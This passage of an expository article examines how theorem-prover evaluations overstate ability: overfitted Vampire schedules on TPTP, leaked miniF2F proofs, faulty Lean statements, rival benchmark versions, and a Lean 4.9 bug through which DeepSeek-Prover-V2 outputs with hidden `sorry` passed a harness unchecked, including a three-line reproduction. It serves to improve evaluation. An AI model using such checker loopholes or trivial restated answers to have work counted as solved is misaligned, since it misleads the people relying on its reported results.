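Suppose the collection has four strategies and the library has six problems. The table gives solving times in seconds, and a dash means the strategy fails.

| Strategy | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
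|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| B | – | 3 | – | 3 | 4 | – |
| C | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |

With a budget of ten seconds, the greedy method starts by giving A two seconds, which solves three problems at a rate of 1.5 per second. It then gives B four seconds to solve P4 and P5, and D three seconds to solve P6, the only problem left. The schedule solves all six problems in nine seconds. C gets no time, even though it solves half the library by itself.

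The table doesn't show why D solved P6. If D's settings suit that type of problem, D will solve others like it. But if D solved P6 only because the formulas happened to be in a helpful order, a third of the schedule's time is wasted on every new problem that A and B fail to solve.

### The luck in choosing the best of many

The effect of luck is easiest to calculate when a developer picks one variant of a prover by its score on one test set. Take the introduction's example of 244 problems and 100 variants that would each solve 50% in the long run. Chance alone makes their scores differ, with a standard error of

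$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{244}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 percentage points. The scores roughly follow a bell curve. One variant has a 0.69% chance of scoring more than 2.46 standard errors above the true rate, so the chance that at least one of 100 independent variants does so is 1 − 0.9931^100, or about 50%. The average for the best of 100 is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard errors. Since 2.51 × 3.2 is about 8, the winner is expected to score the 58% given in the introduction.

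The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 4.9 points for the best of 10 to 10.4 points for the best of 1,000. A larger test set reduces it. With 7,866 problems, the best of 100 would score only 1.4 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same effect on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Some companies tested several private variants there and published only the best. In the paper's simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way.

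The calculation assumes that the variants' results are independent. Variants of one prover share most of their code, so they tend to solve the same easy problems and fail on the same hard ones. If a test set happens to suit all of them, every score rises together, and choosing the highest gains nothing from that shared luck. When any two scores have correlation ρ, only the part of the luck that differs between variants matters, and the expected excess shrinks to

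$$2.51 \times 3.2 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about 2.5 points instead of 8.

Real variants also differ in ability, so the highest scorer is often a good choice. Its developers go wrong only if they report the score they used to choose it. The calculation gives no direct answer for schedules, because a developer chooses a combination of hundreds of strategies and time limits instead of one variant. Only an experiment can show how large the excess is.

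### Testing schedules on unseen problems

Bártek and colleagues took 7,866 first-order problems from TPTP, leaving out those known to have no proof, and collected strategies for 20 days on 120 processor cores. They then repeatedly split the problems at random, each time building a schedule on 80% of them and testing it on the other 20%.

The strategies could have leaked information, since the researchers had found each one by working on a particular problem. For each split, they therefore discarded every strategy whose original problem was in the test set. To prepare for this, they had ignored a random half of the problems in each round of collection, along with the strategies found for them. Many problems therefore had several strategies with different origins, so discarding some did not greatly reduce the number of problems covered. A small leak probably remained, because the researchers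 had used results from the whole library to decide how often to try each option value.

With a budget of about 32 seconds per problem, the ordinary greedy schedule solved 5,986 problems in training and 5,616 in testing, averaged over 50 splits and scaled to the full library. A developer who reported the training score would claim 76% when the schedule solves 71% of unseen problems. The default strategy solved 54% with four times as much time, so almost four-fifths of the schedule's apparent lead over it carried over to the test problems.

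However, these test problems came from TPTP, as did the training problems. A random split of TPTP often puts very similar problems in both sets, so a new kind of problem would be a harder test.

Regularization means restricting how closely a method can fit its training data, in the hope that it will do better on new data. Bártek and colleagues tried four changes to the greedy method:

- Adding a fixed amount to every time slice, so that a slightly slower problem can still succeed.
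- Multiplying every time slice by a constant, for the same reason.
- Giving a reduced reward for solving a problem again. A problem counts fully the first time, β the second time, β² the third time and so on. In the toy example, a β of 0.6 would replace D with three seconds of C, which solves P1 and P3 again.
- Giving more weight to the number of problems solved. The ordinary method maximises n/t, where n is the number of new problems and t is the extra time. The changed method maximises n^α/t. With α at 1, solving one problem in two seconds beats solving two in five seconds, but with α at 1.7 the order reverses.

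The table shows the best value that they found for each change at the 32-second budget.

| Change | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,986 | 5,616 | 370 |
| Fixed addition of about 5 milliseconds | 5,971 | 5,621 | 350 |
| Slices 10% longer | 5,946 | 5,626 | 320 |
| Reward for repeated solutions, β = 0.3 | 5,955 | 5,641 | 314 |
| More weight on number solved, α = 1.7 | 5,905 | 5,704 | 201 |

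The last change narrowed the gap by 169 problems, nearly half, but only 88 of those came from a higher test score. The other 81 came from a lower training score. The researchers also chose these values by their test scores, so the best-of-many effect applies here too. It is probably small for α, since every value they tried from 1.1 to 2.0 improved the test score. Combining α = 1.7 with a fixed addition to each slice gained only three more problems.

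Searching harder for the best schedule mostly led to more overfitting. For a schedule with a budget of about two minutes, an exact optimisation program took over 16 hours to find the best possible schedule for the training problems, while the greedy method took less than a minute. The exact schedule solved 45 more training problems than the greedy one but only 8.5 more test problems, on the same scale, so about four-fifths of the extra gain did not carry over.

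The collection phase showed a similar effect. Step 2 typically made a strategy about three times faster on the problem the researchers had found it for. Without the rule that restores default values, this tuning would have reduced the number of problems a strategy solved across the library by about 16% on average, but with the rule the number rose by about 9%.

Lucky timing measurements can make a schedule look better than it is, even on the problems used to build it. The researchers built a long schedule from all their data and ran it in Vampire on another computer. They expected 6,789 solutions from their records, but Vampire found 6,612. Of the 178 expected solutions that were missing, 121 had been due at the very end of their original time slices. When the researchers measured these again, most typically took longer than recorded. The greedy method had favoured the luckiest measurements,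 so the researchers recommend measuring the chosen strategies again before a competition.

In the simulation, that schedule solved all but seven of the 6,796 problems that any strategy could solve, in roughly the time CASC allows. A single schedule can therefore cover nearly all the old problems that Vampire can solve. Bártek and colleagues conclude that CASC needs a substantial set of unseen problems each year to avoid becoming mainly a memorisation contest.

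### Separate schedules for different problems

Developers can specialise further by giving each class of problems its own schedule, as E does. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda's *Cautious Specialization of Strategy Schedules* tested this on the same data. When problems were sorted into three classes at random, the training score rose but the test score fell, because each schedule was tuned on fewer examples and the classes reflected no real difference between the problems. Sorting by size instead raised both scores for all but the longest budgets.

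They also tried a machine-learning method that divides the time among strategies using many features of the problem. With a budget of about half a second, it solved 62.0% of training problems and 56.6% of test problems, against 53.0% and 51.1% for the schedules sorted by size. The learned method overfitted more but solved more unseen problems. The gap between training and test scores is a measure of how much to discount a training score, but the test score is the better basis for choosing between methods.

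### When users' problems differ from the library

Developers can argue that tuning to a library is legitimate when users' problems resemble it. The same argument supported CASC's former batch division. *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024) describes Grackle, a tool that searches for strategies that together solve as many problems as possible in a user's collection. Vampire's *Releases* page lists a separate schedule for problems from Sledgehammer, which sends goals from the proof assistant Isabelle to automated provers.

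How much of a tuned score carries over depends on how closely the new problems resemble those used for tuning. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) tuned a separate Vampire strategy on each of four problem collections: TPTP, and problems from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. The strategies tuned on TPTP and Mizar beat the default on both, but generally did worse than it on Isabelle and Coq problems. This result concerns single strategies, and a schedule that tries many different ones may carry over better.

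The same researchers trained neural networks to choose which clause Vampire processes next. Each network helped on its own collection, but on other collections it eventually did worse than no network. The one exception was a network trained on TPTP that helped with Mizar problems, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the 1,840 Mizar problems that TPTP includes. The researchers suspect but have not confirmed that the networks mainly learned to handle the way each collection translates its problems into first-order logic. A single network trained on all four collections did almost as well on each as the specialised ones.

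cvc5, an SMT solver that also enters CASC, seems to solve only slightly fewer Mizar problems with strategies tuned for competition than with strategies tuned for Mizar. *Machine Learning for Quantifier Selection in cvc5* (2024) reports that the three competition strategies that best complement one another solved 1,516 held-out Mizar problems, while three strategies that Grackle had found for Mizar solved 1,552.

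A direct test of the reply would fix a schedule tuned on TPTP, collect problems that users send afterwards, and compare the schedule on them with the default strategy and with one tuned on the same users' earlier problems. The new problems should come from whole projects not used in the tuning. Chvalovský and colleagues did this for Coq by testing on separate packages. Their network solved 248% more problems in training but 94% more in testing. For Mizar, where they split the problems at random, the figures were 113% and 101%. They suggest that the stricter separation may explain the larger drop for Coq, although the two collections also differ in difficulty. If so, random splits of TPTP underestimate how much of a tuned score a user with a new project would lose.

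## The miniF2F benchmark: leaked proofs, faulty statements and rival versions

Developers of language-model provers also test them on a public collection, miniF2F, but it is far smaller than TPTP and gets no new problems each year. Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu released it in 2021. It has 488 problems, 244 for validation and 244 for testing, taken from textbooks and from contests such as the American AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each problem is stated both formally and in English. The easiest need only a single calculation, such as proving that 2 ∗ 6 = 100 when a ∗ b is defined as a^b + b^a, while others are among the hardest problems ever set for school pupils.

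### Scores and attempt budgets

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, ran five provers on the original test half with 32 attempts per problem. The table gives these results, followed by four scores that developers reported for their own provers.

| Prover | Test score | Problems solved | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 122 | 32 |
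| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 142 | 32 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 159 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 179 | 32 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 200 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, largest model | 88.9% | 217 | 8,192 |
| Kimina-Prover with test-time training | 92.2% | 225 | no fixed number |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 97.1% | 237 | 72 |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 243 | undisclosed |

The first prover in the table dates from 2024. The most recent score is 97.1%, which Meituan's LongCat team reported in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* in March 2026.

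Only the first five scores use the same budget. The two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scores differ by 15.5 points, but the model and the number of attempts both changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. LongCat-Flash-Prover solved more problems than the largest DeepSeek model with less than a hundredth of the attempts. But it can send a draft to Lean, read the errors and revise, so one of its attempts may include several rounds of checking.

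Near the top of the scale, the benchmark barely separates provers. The difference between 97.1% and 99.6% is only six problems, so errors in a handful of formal statements would affect scores as much as a real difference in skill.

### Proofs in public repositories

Many of miniF2F's test problems have had public Lean proofs for years. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024) reports that miniF2F's own repository contained complete proofs for 72 of the 244. These are in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, but translate directly into Lean 4. Another 12 problems, all from the IMO, had proofs in the repository of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, or in Compfiles, a catalogue of formal competition proofs. In total, at least 84 test problems (34%) had public proofs, including 12 of the 19 IMO problems. All of these proofs were available on GitHub, and almost every modern language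 model trains on public code from there.

Models could have seen the 84 proofs, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether any prover reproduces them. These particular leaks can explain only part of a high score. A prover that had memorised all 84 proofs and could do nothing else would score 34%. To reach a score of 237, LongCat-Flash-Prover must have solved at least 153 of the other 160 problems.

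The other 160 problems are less safe from leakage now than in 2024. Ospanov and colleagues have since published a corrected version of miniF2F with a formal proof of every problem, to show that each corrected statement is provable. A model trained on later copies of GitHub may therefore have seen a proof of every test problem. Ospanov and colleagues ask developers not to train on the test half, and preferably not on the validation half, which they often reuse for training.

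They also suspect contamination in autoformalizers, which are models that translate English problems into Lean. Lean experts accepted 88.1% of the translations that Kimina, a specialised autoformalizer, made of the original test half, and 79.5% after the researchers corrected the English statements. The rate for Herald, another specialised autoformalizer, fell from 55.3% to 51.6%, while the rate for OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. These results would be consistent with the specialised models having seen the original pairs of English and Lean statements. But the corrections also made some statements longer and more exact, which may suit a general reasoning model better than a specialised translator.

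Developers try to limit contamination by filtering their training data. The LongCat team reports decontaminating its first set of training examples. A simple filter removes any document that shares a long run of consecutive words or symbols with a test problem. This catches exact copies of the miniF2F files, but small edits break up the matching runs. The square root function is `real.sqrt` in Lean 3 and `Real.sqrt` in Lean 4, and an author may have renamed the variables or reordered the hypotheses. An English solution to an IMO problem can reveal the key idea even if it shares no text with the formal statement.

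A filter that ignores names and order, as Weber's normaliser did for SMT problems, would catch more copies. It would also delete more examples that aren't copies, since many school-level inequalities look alike without the names. And a filter works only on data that the developer controls, so someone who builds a prover on another company's base model cannot remove the data that model was already trained on.

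### Renaming the identifiers

Changing the names in a problem can show whether a model depends on familiar text. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tried this on the Natural Number Game, a public Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from Peano's axioms, which are basic rules about zero and the "next number" operation. Its 68 problems cover topics such as addition, powers and inequalities. A proof may use only earlier definitions and theorems and a few elementary tactics, so the model cannot look up a result in Mathlib.

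Li replaced characters at random in the name of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem. At noise level λ, each character changes with probability

$$P = \lambda^{2.5},$$

and the program also inserts characters with probability 0.4P and deletes them with probability 0.3P. Li used six levels from 0 to 1. At 0.4, about 10% of the characters change, at 0.8 about 57%, and at 1 nothing recognisable remains. Five models attempted every problem five times at each level.

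The table shows how likely differences in accuracy as large as those observed would be if the noise had no effect.

| Model | p-value for accuracy | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | accuracy falls |
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | accuracy falls |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | no significant change |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | no significant change |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | no significant change |

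Li concludes that the general-purpose models rely on matching familiar names, while the three trained for long reasoning work from the logical structure. The first claim goes a little too far, because a name like `add_comm` describes what a theorem does, and a model that uses it isn't necessarily recalling a memorised proof. The second claim is based on failing to find a drop, which is weaker than showing that there was none. With five runs per level, the test could miss a modest drop, and GPT-5's result is close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

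All five models took significantly longer on the renamed problems. Li attributes the delay to reconstructing the logical context. Random strings also take more tokens to read and write than ordinary words, so part of the delay may be unrelated to reasoning.

A model could recognise Peano arithmetic under any names, since renaming leaves the structure intact, but Li found no mention of this in any model's output. The result is some evidence that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can work in elementary arithmetic without familiar names. It doesn't rule out that the prover has memorised particular miniF2F proofs. The test would be hard to repeat on miniF2F, because the problems rely on Mathlib, and scrambling Mathlib's names would stop a prover from using the library.

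### Training on the test statements

A developer can also train a prover on the test problems without having seen any proofs of them. In an ordinary evaluation, every attempt is sampled from the same fixed model. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026) uses the term inference-time scaling for methods that add computation during testing but leave the model's parameters unchanged. In test-time reinforcement learning, developers run the usual training loop on the test statements and so change the parameters during the test. Each proof that Lean accepts makes the model more likely to write similar proofs in later attempts.

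If practice on related problems raises the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.1% to 1%, its chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 3.2% to 27.5% (see the table in the introduction). The model earns no reward on a problem it never solves, so it can't learn from that problem directly. Developers therefore add easier steps, such as lemmas that the model proposes and then tries to prove. Kimina-Prover reached its reported 92.2% with a search of this kind.

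All 225 of those proofs may be valid. The score measures how many of these 244 statements the system can prove when it may practise on them for as long as its developers choose. That is useful to someone with a fixed list of theorems to prove, and CASC's former batch division was useful in the same way. Other users can't infer from the score how well the model would do on a new theorem in 32 attempts.

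The score also does not belong in a table of pass@k results, because the attempts come from a series of different models, each shaped by earlier successes, and so are not independent draws. A fairer comparison would report the total computation, including the practice, and let the rival system use the same amount. To find out whether practice taught the model anything general, its developers could freeze it afterwards and test it on problems from other sources.

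If a formal statement is accidentally trivial, practice of this kind gives the model every chance to find that out.

### How a faulty statement changes a score

The same kind of mistake in a formal statement can make one problem impossible to prove and another trivial. Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected examples from several benchmarks.

CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, includes one from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. The task is to show that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version left out the hypothesis that the 997 points are distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false and no prover can legitimately prove it.

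In ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises, a missing hypothesis instead made one exercise almost trivial. The exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is one whose size is the highest power of p that divides the size of the group, and a subgroup is normal if the group can be divided by it to form a quotient group. The textbook proof takes p = 13 and uses a counting argument. The Lean version only requires p to be a natural number, so a proof can take p = 1, where the subgroup contains only the identity element and is automatically normal.

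Subtraction on natural numbers caused this fault:

```
theorem u_math_684 (t : Nat) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
  let P := t^2 - 12*t + 180
  P = 160 ↔ t = 2 := by sorry
```

In ordinary arithmetic, t = 2 gives 4 − 24 + 180 = 160, as the problem intends. In `Nat`, 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180. The same happens for every t from 1 to 6, because t² is smaller than 12t. The claim that P equals 160 exactly when t equals 2 therefore fails at t = 2, so the statement cannot be proved.

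Contradictory hypotheses always make a problem easier, since anything follows from a contradiction. A problem proposed for the 2011 IMO concerns an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b, whose shortest period is N. An early CombiBench version expressed "shortest" like this:

```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

Under this hypothesis, no number below N is a period of the word W. But zero is below N, and Lean counts it as a period because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypothesis is therefore false, and a prover needs only a few lines to derive a contradiction and conclude whatever the problem requires, without using any facts about words. Restricting the condition to numbers greater than zero fixes the error. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected both this statement and the one about midpoints.

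Some faults come from library definitions that differ from school mathematics. One miniF2F problem assumes that the cube root of r and its reciprocal add up to 3, and requires a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers through complex numbers, so (−8)^(1/3) equals 1 rather than the −2 taught in school. Under that definition, a negative value of r satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion. Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal proof that the original statement is false. Kimina-Prover solved a version with the extra hypothesis that r is not negative.

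### The miniF2F-v2 audit

Ospanov and colleagues compared the English and Lean versions of all 488 miniF2F problems by hand. More than half of the pairs did not match, and they changed over 300 Lean statements. They found 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test half. One of these was unprovable only because a pair of brackets was missing.

Simplification was much more common. In a 1983 IMO problem, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds, but miniF2F includes only the inequality. In an AMC problem, they had to find the largest value of an expression, but the Lean version only requires a proof that the value never exceeds 112, not that it can equal 112.

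The researchers released two corrected versions. In miniF2F-v2s (for "simplified"), the English and Lean statements match and both give the answer. In miniF2F-v2c (for "competition"), the IMO and AMC problems are in their original form, so a prover has to find the answer before proving it correct.

The next table shows how the corrections in miniF2F-v2s changed the number of test problems solved with 32 attempts. The researchers sorted the simplified problems into two groups by severity. The zeros occur where the statements were unprovable.

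| Prover | Simplified (40) | Excessively simplified (45) | Unprovable (13) | All 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 29 → 23 | 21 → 10 | 0 → 4 | 50.0% → 41.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 30 → 24 | 33 → 13 | 0 → 4 | 58.2% → 48.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 31 → 25 | 33 → 24 | 0 → 5 | 65.2% → 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 36 → 29 | 37 → 27 | 0 → 5 | 73.4% → 68.1% |
| Goedel-V2 | 37 → 33 | 42 → 36 | 0 → 8 | 82.0% → 74.2% |

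Simplified statements had raised the old scores, and impossible ones had lowered them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost 17 problems when the researchers undid the simplifications and gained five that had been impossible to prove. If the groups don't overlap, that is a net loss of 12, nearly all of its overall fall. Goedel-V2 lost ten and gained eight, but its total fell by about 19. Most of that fall therefore came from problems outside these groups, where the researchers made other changes or the prover was less lucky the second time.

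Correcting the 45 excessively simplified problems lowered the weaker provers' scores the most. Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 33 of them before the correction and 13 after it, while Goedel-V2 still solved 36. The gap between the two grew from 9 problems to 23, so the faulty statements had also hidden part of it.

Some of the lost problems did not become harder mathematically. One exercise asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version describes the points by four real numbers that satisfy the equations. The corrected version defines the curve and the line as sets in Mathlib's Euclidean plane and uses Mathlib's distance function. It is closer to the English, but much of the extra work is handling Mathlib's definitions, so a prover that fails on it may still be able to find the distance.

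The competition version has its own weakness, which is that a prover can sometimes answer a problem by restating it. For a 1997 IMO problem, the prover must replace a `sorry` with the set of solutions to an equation and then prove that the set is correct. If it defines the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation", the proof is trivial and the kernel accepts it, so somebody must check that each answer is explicit.

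The audit also found 13 unprovable statements, so a prover can solve at most 231 of the original 244 test problems, or 94.7%. LongCat-Flash-Prover (97.1%) and Seed-Prover (99.6%) both scored higher. Unless their harnesses accepted invalid proofs, their developers must have used a version with some of the statements repaired. Kimina-Prover's developers, for example, had already repaired five unprovable problems, but those repairs alone would raise the maximum to at most 236, one short of LongCat-Flash-Prover's 237.

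### From the English problem to the proof

Olympiad contestants read problems in ordinary language. To imitate this, Ospanov and colleagues gave the English statement to an autoformalizer, which had up to 128 tries to translate it into Lean, and passed the translation to a prover, which had 32 tries to prove it. Lean experts then compared what the prover had proved with the original problem.

The best pair on the test half was the Kimina autoformalizer with Goedel-V2. On the original miniF2F, this pair produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified statements earned no credit. About 69 of the 244 problems had therefore counted as solved only because their statements were oversimplified. The two figures were 74.2% and 69.7% on miniF2F-v2s, and 65.6% and 61.5% on miniF2F-v2c. The paper's abstract gives 36% and 40% for the original benchmark,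 both lower than this pair's 49.2%.

The original miniF2F does so badly under strict marking partly because some of its English statements were reworded to match the simplified Lean ones. Even a faithful translation of a reworded statement is easier than the problem the contestants faced.

Researchers had missed much of this because they used language models to judge the translations. An automated judge accepted 97.5% of Herald's translations of the original test half, while Lean experts accepted 62.7%. For the Kimina autoformalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. The judge accepted translations with small differences in wording that changed the meaning.

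### Automatic checks on five benchmarks

Comparing statements by hand takes experts a long time, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for common faults and ran them on five benchmarks. These were miniF2F, ProofNet, CombiBench, FormalMath (5,560 problems from school to undergraduate level) and ProverBench (15 recent AIME problems and 310 from textbooks and tutorials).

One program looks for subtraction on natural numbers. When it finds a − b, it has Lean try to prove from the hypotheses that b is no larger than a. A successful proof shows that the subtraction is safe. If the attempt fails, the program reports a finding, although a more skilful proof might have succeeded. Other programs look for square roots of possibly negative numbers and for division by a possibly zero number, since Lean defines the result of dividing by zero as 0.

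A finding counts as certified only when the program has hard evidence, such as specific values that make the statement false, a contradiction derived from the hypotheses, or an axiom in the problem file. The audit produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were certified.

| Benchmark | Variants | Problems, with repeats | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
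| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing the number of findings by the number of problems does not give an error rate. miniF2F appears seven times, and two of its variants contain the same statements, split differently into training and test problems. One statement can also trigger several checks. Some errors also go uncounted, because no program can detect that a statement leaves out the second half of an IMO problem.

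The number of findings isn't a reliable guide to which version is better. An early copy of one Lean 4 version of miniF2F had 79 findings, 13 of them certified. After the maintainer corrected some statements, the version had 135 findings, but only six were certified.

ProverBench accounts for more than half of the certified defects, and 199 of its 208 defects are axioms in the problem files. If the harness doesn't check for axioms, even a true one can let a prover cite what it should have proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning axioms from benchmark files. They also suggest stating unsolved problems with Lean's `proof_wanted` command instead of `sorry`, which stops other proofs from citing the unproved theorem.

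One ProverBench problem is also wrong in the English, so even an accurate translation into Lean would be wrong. The problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)^n, with u and x swapped. The Lean version adds another error by not defining u.

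The audit and miniF2F-v2 contradict each other on one point. Ospanov and colleagues state that Lean accepts a formal proof of every problem in their corrected versions, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report eight certified defects in each corrected version, including three statements with counterexamples. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample. The two groups may have examined different copies of the files, or one of them has made a mistake.

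Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. The original statements were all unprovable, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of them. They solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Because scores could only rise, this test shows that faulty statements had lowered the provers' scores, but not how much other faults had raised them. To examine that effect, the researchers compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, in which people had corrected statements that were too weak, and found lower pass rates on ProofNet#.

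Language models can help find the faults that simple programs miss, but they raise many false alarms. The researchers gave several models 92 problems with known labels and asked them to check each for six kinds of error. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, found 87% of the real errors. Only 30% of its warnings were correct, so an expert still has to read every flagged statement.

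### One name, several benchmarks

Each round of corrections has added another version of miniF2F to those in use. Besides the Lean 3 original, developers use a version from the paper *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a Lean 4 version by Kaiyu Yang, one from the Kimina-Prover project, one from the company Harmonic, and now miniF2F-v2s and miniF2F-v2c. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that researchers often don't report in their papers which version they used.

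The versions can differ in what a prover has to show. For a problem from the 1962 IMO, one widely used version assumes that √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is greater than 1/2 and requires a proof that x is less than 1 − √31/8, or about 0.304. Harmonic's version instead assumes that the square root of this difference is greater than 1/2, so the bound becomes 1 − √127/32, or about 0.648. For the problem with the ∗ operation, Harmonic's version drops the definition of ∗ and requires only a proof that 2^6 + 6^2 = 100.

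These differences are large enough to distort a ranking. With 32 attempts, Goedel-V2 scored 82.0% on the original test half, 74.2% on miniF2F-v2s and 72.5% on miniF2F-v2c. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 73.4% on the original. If one paper reported Goedel-V2's result on miniF2F-v2s and another reported DeepSeek's on the original, the provers would seem almost equal, even though Goedel-V2 leads by six to nine points when both are tested on the same version.

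Harmonic also divided the problems into its own training, validation and test sets. A developer who trains on Harmonic's training set and reports a score on the original test half may have unknowingly trained on some of the test problems.

Even careful researchers struggle to hold everything else constant. Ospanov and colleagues gave all five provers the same statements and number of attempts, but they ran Kimina-Prover with Lean 4.17 and three others with Lean 4.9, because those were the versions the provers had been built for. Tactics and library names change between releases, so a proof that works in one version of Lean may fail in another. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore want developers to state the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib that each benchmark targets.

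## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the proofs that Lean never checked

A misformalized problem gives a misleading result even when the checking software works correctly. In 2025, a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek gained points in a different way, because its harness counted some outputs as proofs although Lean's kernel had never checked them.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. On 30 April 2025, Jiang (2025) relayed news of a record on PutnamBench, a Lean benchmark of problems from a competition for North American university students, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum. The larger model had solved 49 problems, while the two rival provers in DeepSeek's comparison had solved seven and eight. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, had already asked DeepSeek for the proofs to check. DeepSeek had published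 its miniF2F proofs but only two of its PutnamBench proofs, which appeared as examples in an appendix to its paper.

### Proofs that relied on a failed search

Less than a day later, Wang Jingting pointed out that both appendix proofs used `apply?` and did little else of substance. This command searches Lean's library for a result that would prove the current claim. It is meant for someone writing a proof interactively, who then replaces it with one of its suggestions, so it has no obvious place in a finished proof.

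When other users ran the proofs, a checking server built for the Kimina prover reported that the first depended on `sorry`, and Pietro Monticone found both incomplete in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. Auguste Poiroux tested all the published miniF2F proofs in the same version and at first found nothing wrong. Monticone then pointed to a proof in the validation half that also contained `apply?`. Poiroux's program had missed it because Lean printed no warning about `sorry`.

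Suspicion soon extended to the whole record. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had relayed a suggestion that the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense. The suggestion was correct for the two proofs in the appendix, but the 49 proofs counted in the record later passed a strict check.

### How the `sorry` stayed hidden

When `apply?` cannot prove the claim, Lean lists partial suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can keep working on the rest of the file.

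In Lean 4.9.0 the usual warning about `sorry` disappeared if the proof also contained an unresolved type level. Lean arranges types in levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes such as a type that contains itself. `Nat` belongs to the lowest level, the type of all types at that level belongs to the next, and so on. Lean usually works out the levels by itself, but a proof can mention a type without giving Lean enough information to do so. Thomas Zhu reduced the fault to three lines:

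```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

`False` is a statement with no proof. The second line mentions a type at an unspecified level and contributes nothing else. The file nevertheless compiled without an error or a `sorry` warning:

1. `apply?` found nothing and inserted a special kind of `sorry`, which Lean otherwise uses after it has reported an error.
2. Lean suppressed later messages about the proof, as it does after an error to spare the user a string of further complaints. Here it had reported no error to begin with.
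3. Because of the unresolved level, Lean abandoned the theorem without adding it to its list of known theorems. The message about this was among those it suppressed.
4. The kernel never received the proof, and a harness that looked only for errors and warnings counted the problem as solved.

The unresolved level in DeepSeek's PutnamBench proofs came from the function `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns the size of a set into a natural number. Such sizes exist at every level, and the proofs did not specify one. The suppression could also hide ordinary mistakes. Monticone found that neither appendix proof compiled even with a plain `sorry` in place of `apply?`, although Zhu suspected that DeepSeek had lost some indentation when printing one of them.

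The fault was in Lean's front end, which reads files, runs tactics and prints messages. The kernel never accepted a false theorem, so the fault did not affect the logic. After the three lines above, `f` did not exist, so a later proof could not cite it.

Experienced users needed about a day to work this out. Zhu first blamed the program that passes code to Lean and returns its messages. He then suspected that the hundreds of suggestions from `apply?` had pushed the warning past a limit on the number of messages. On 2 May he reproduced the fault in a new project without that program and withdrew both explanations.

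Lean's developers have since fixed the fault, but accounts differ on when. Zhu says it affected versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected versions before 4.20.0. The later version number may reflect a related bug that Zhu found in 4.19.0, where Lean does report an error but its command for listing axioms then shows an unproved theorem as depending on no axioms.

### DeepSeek's account before and after

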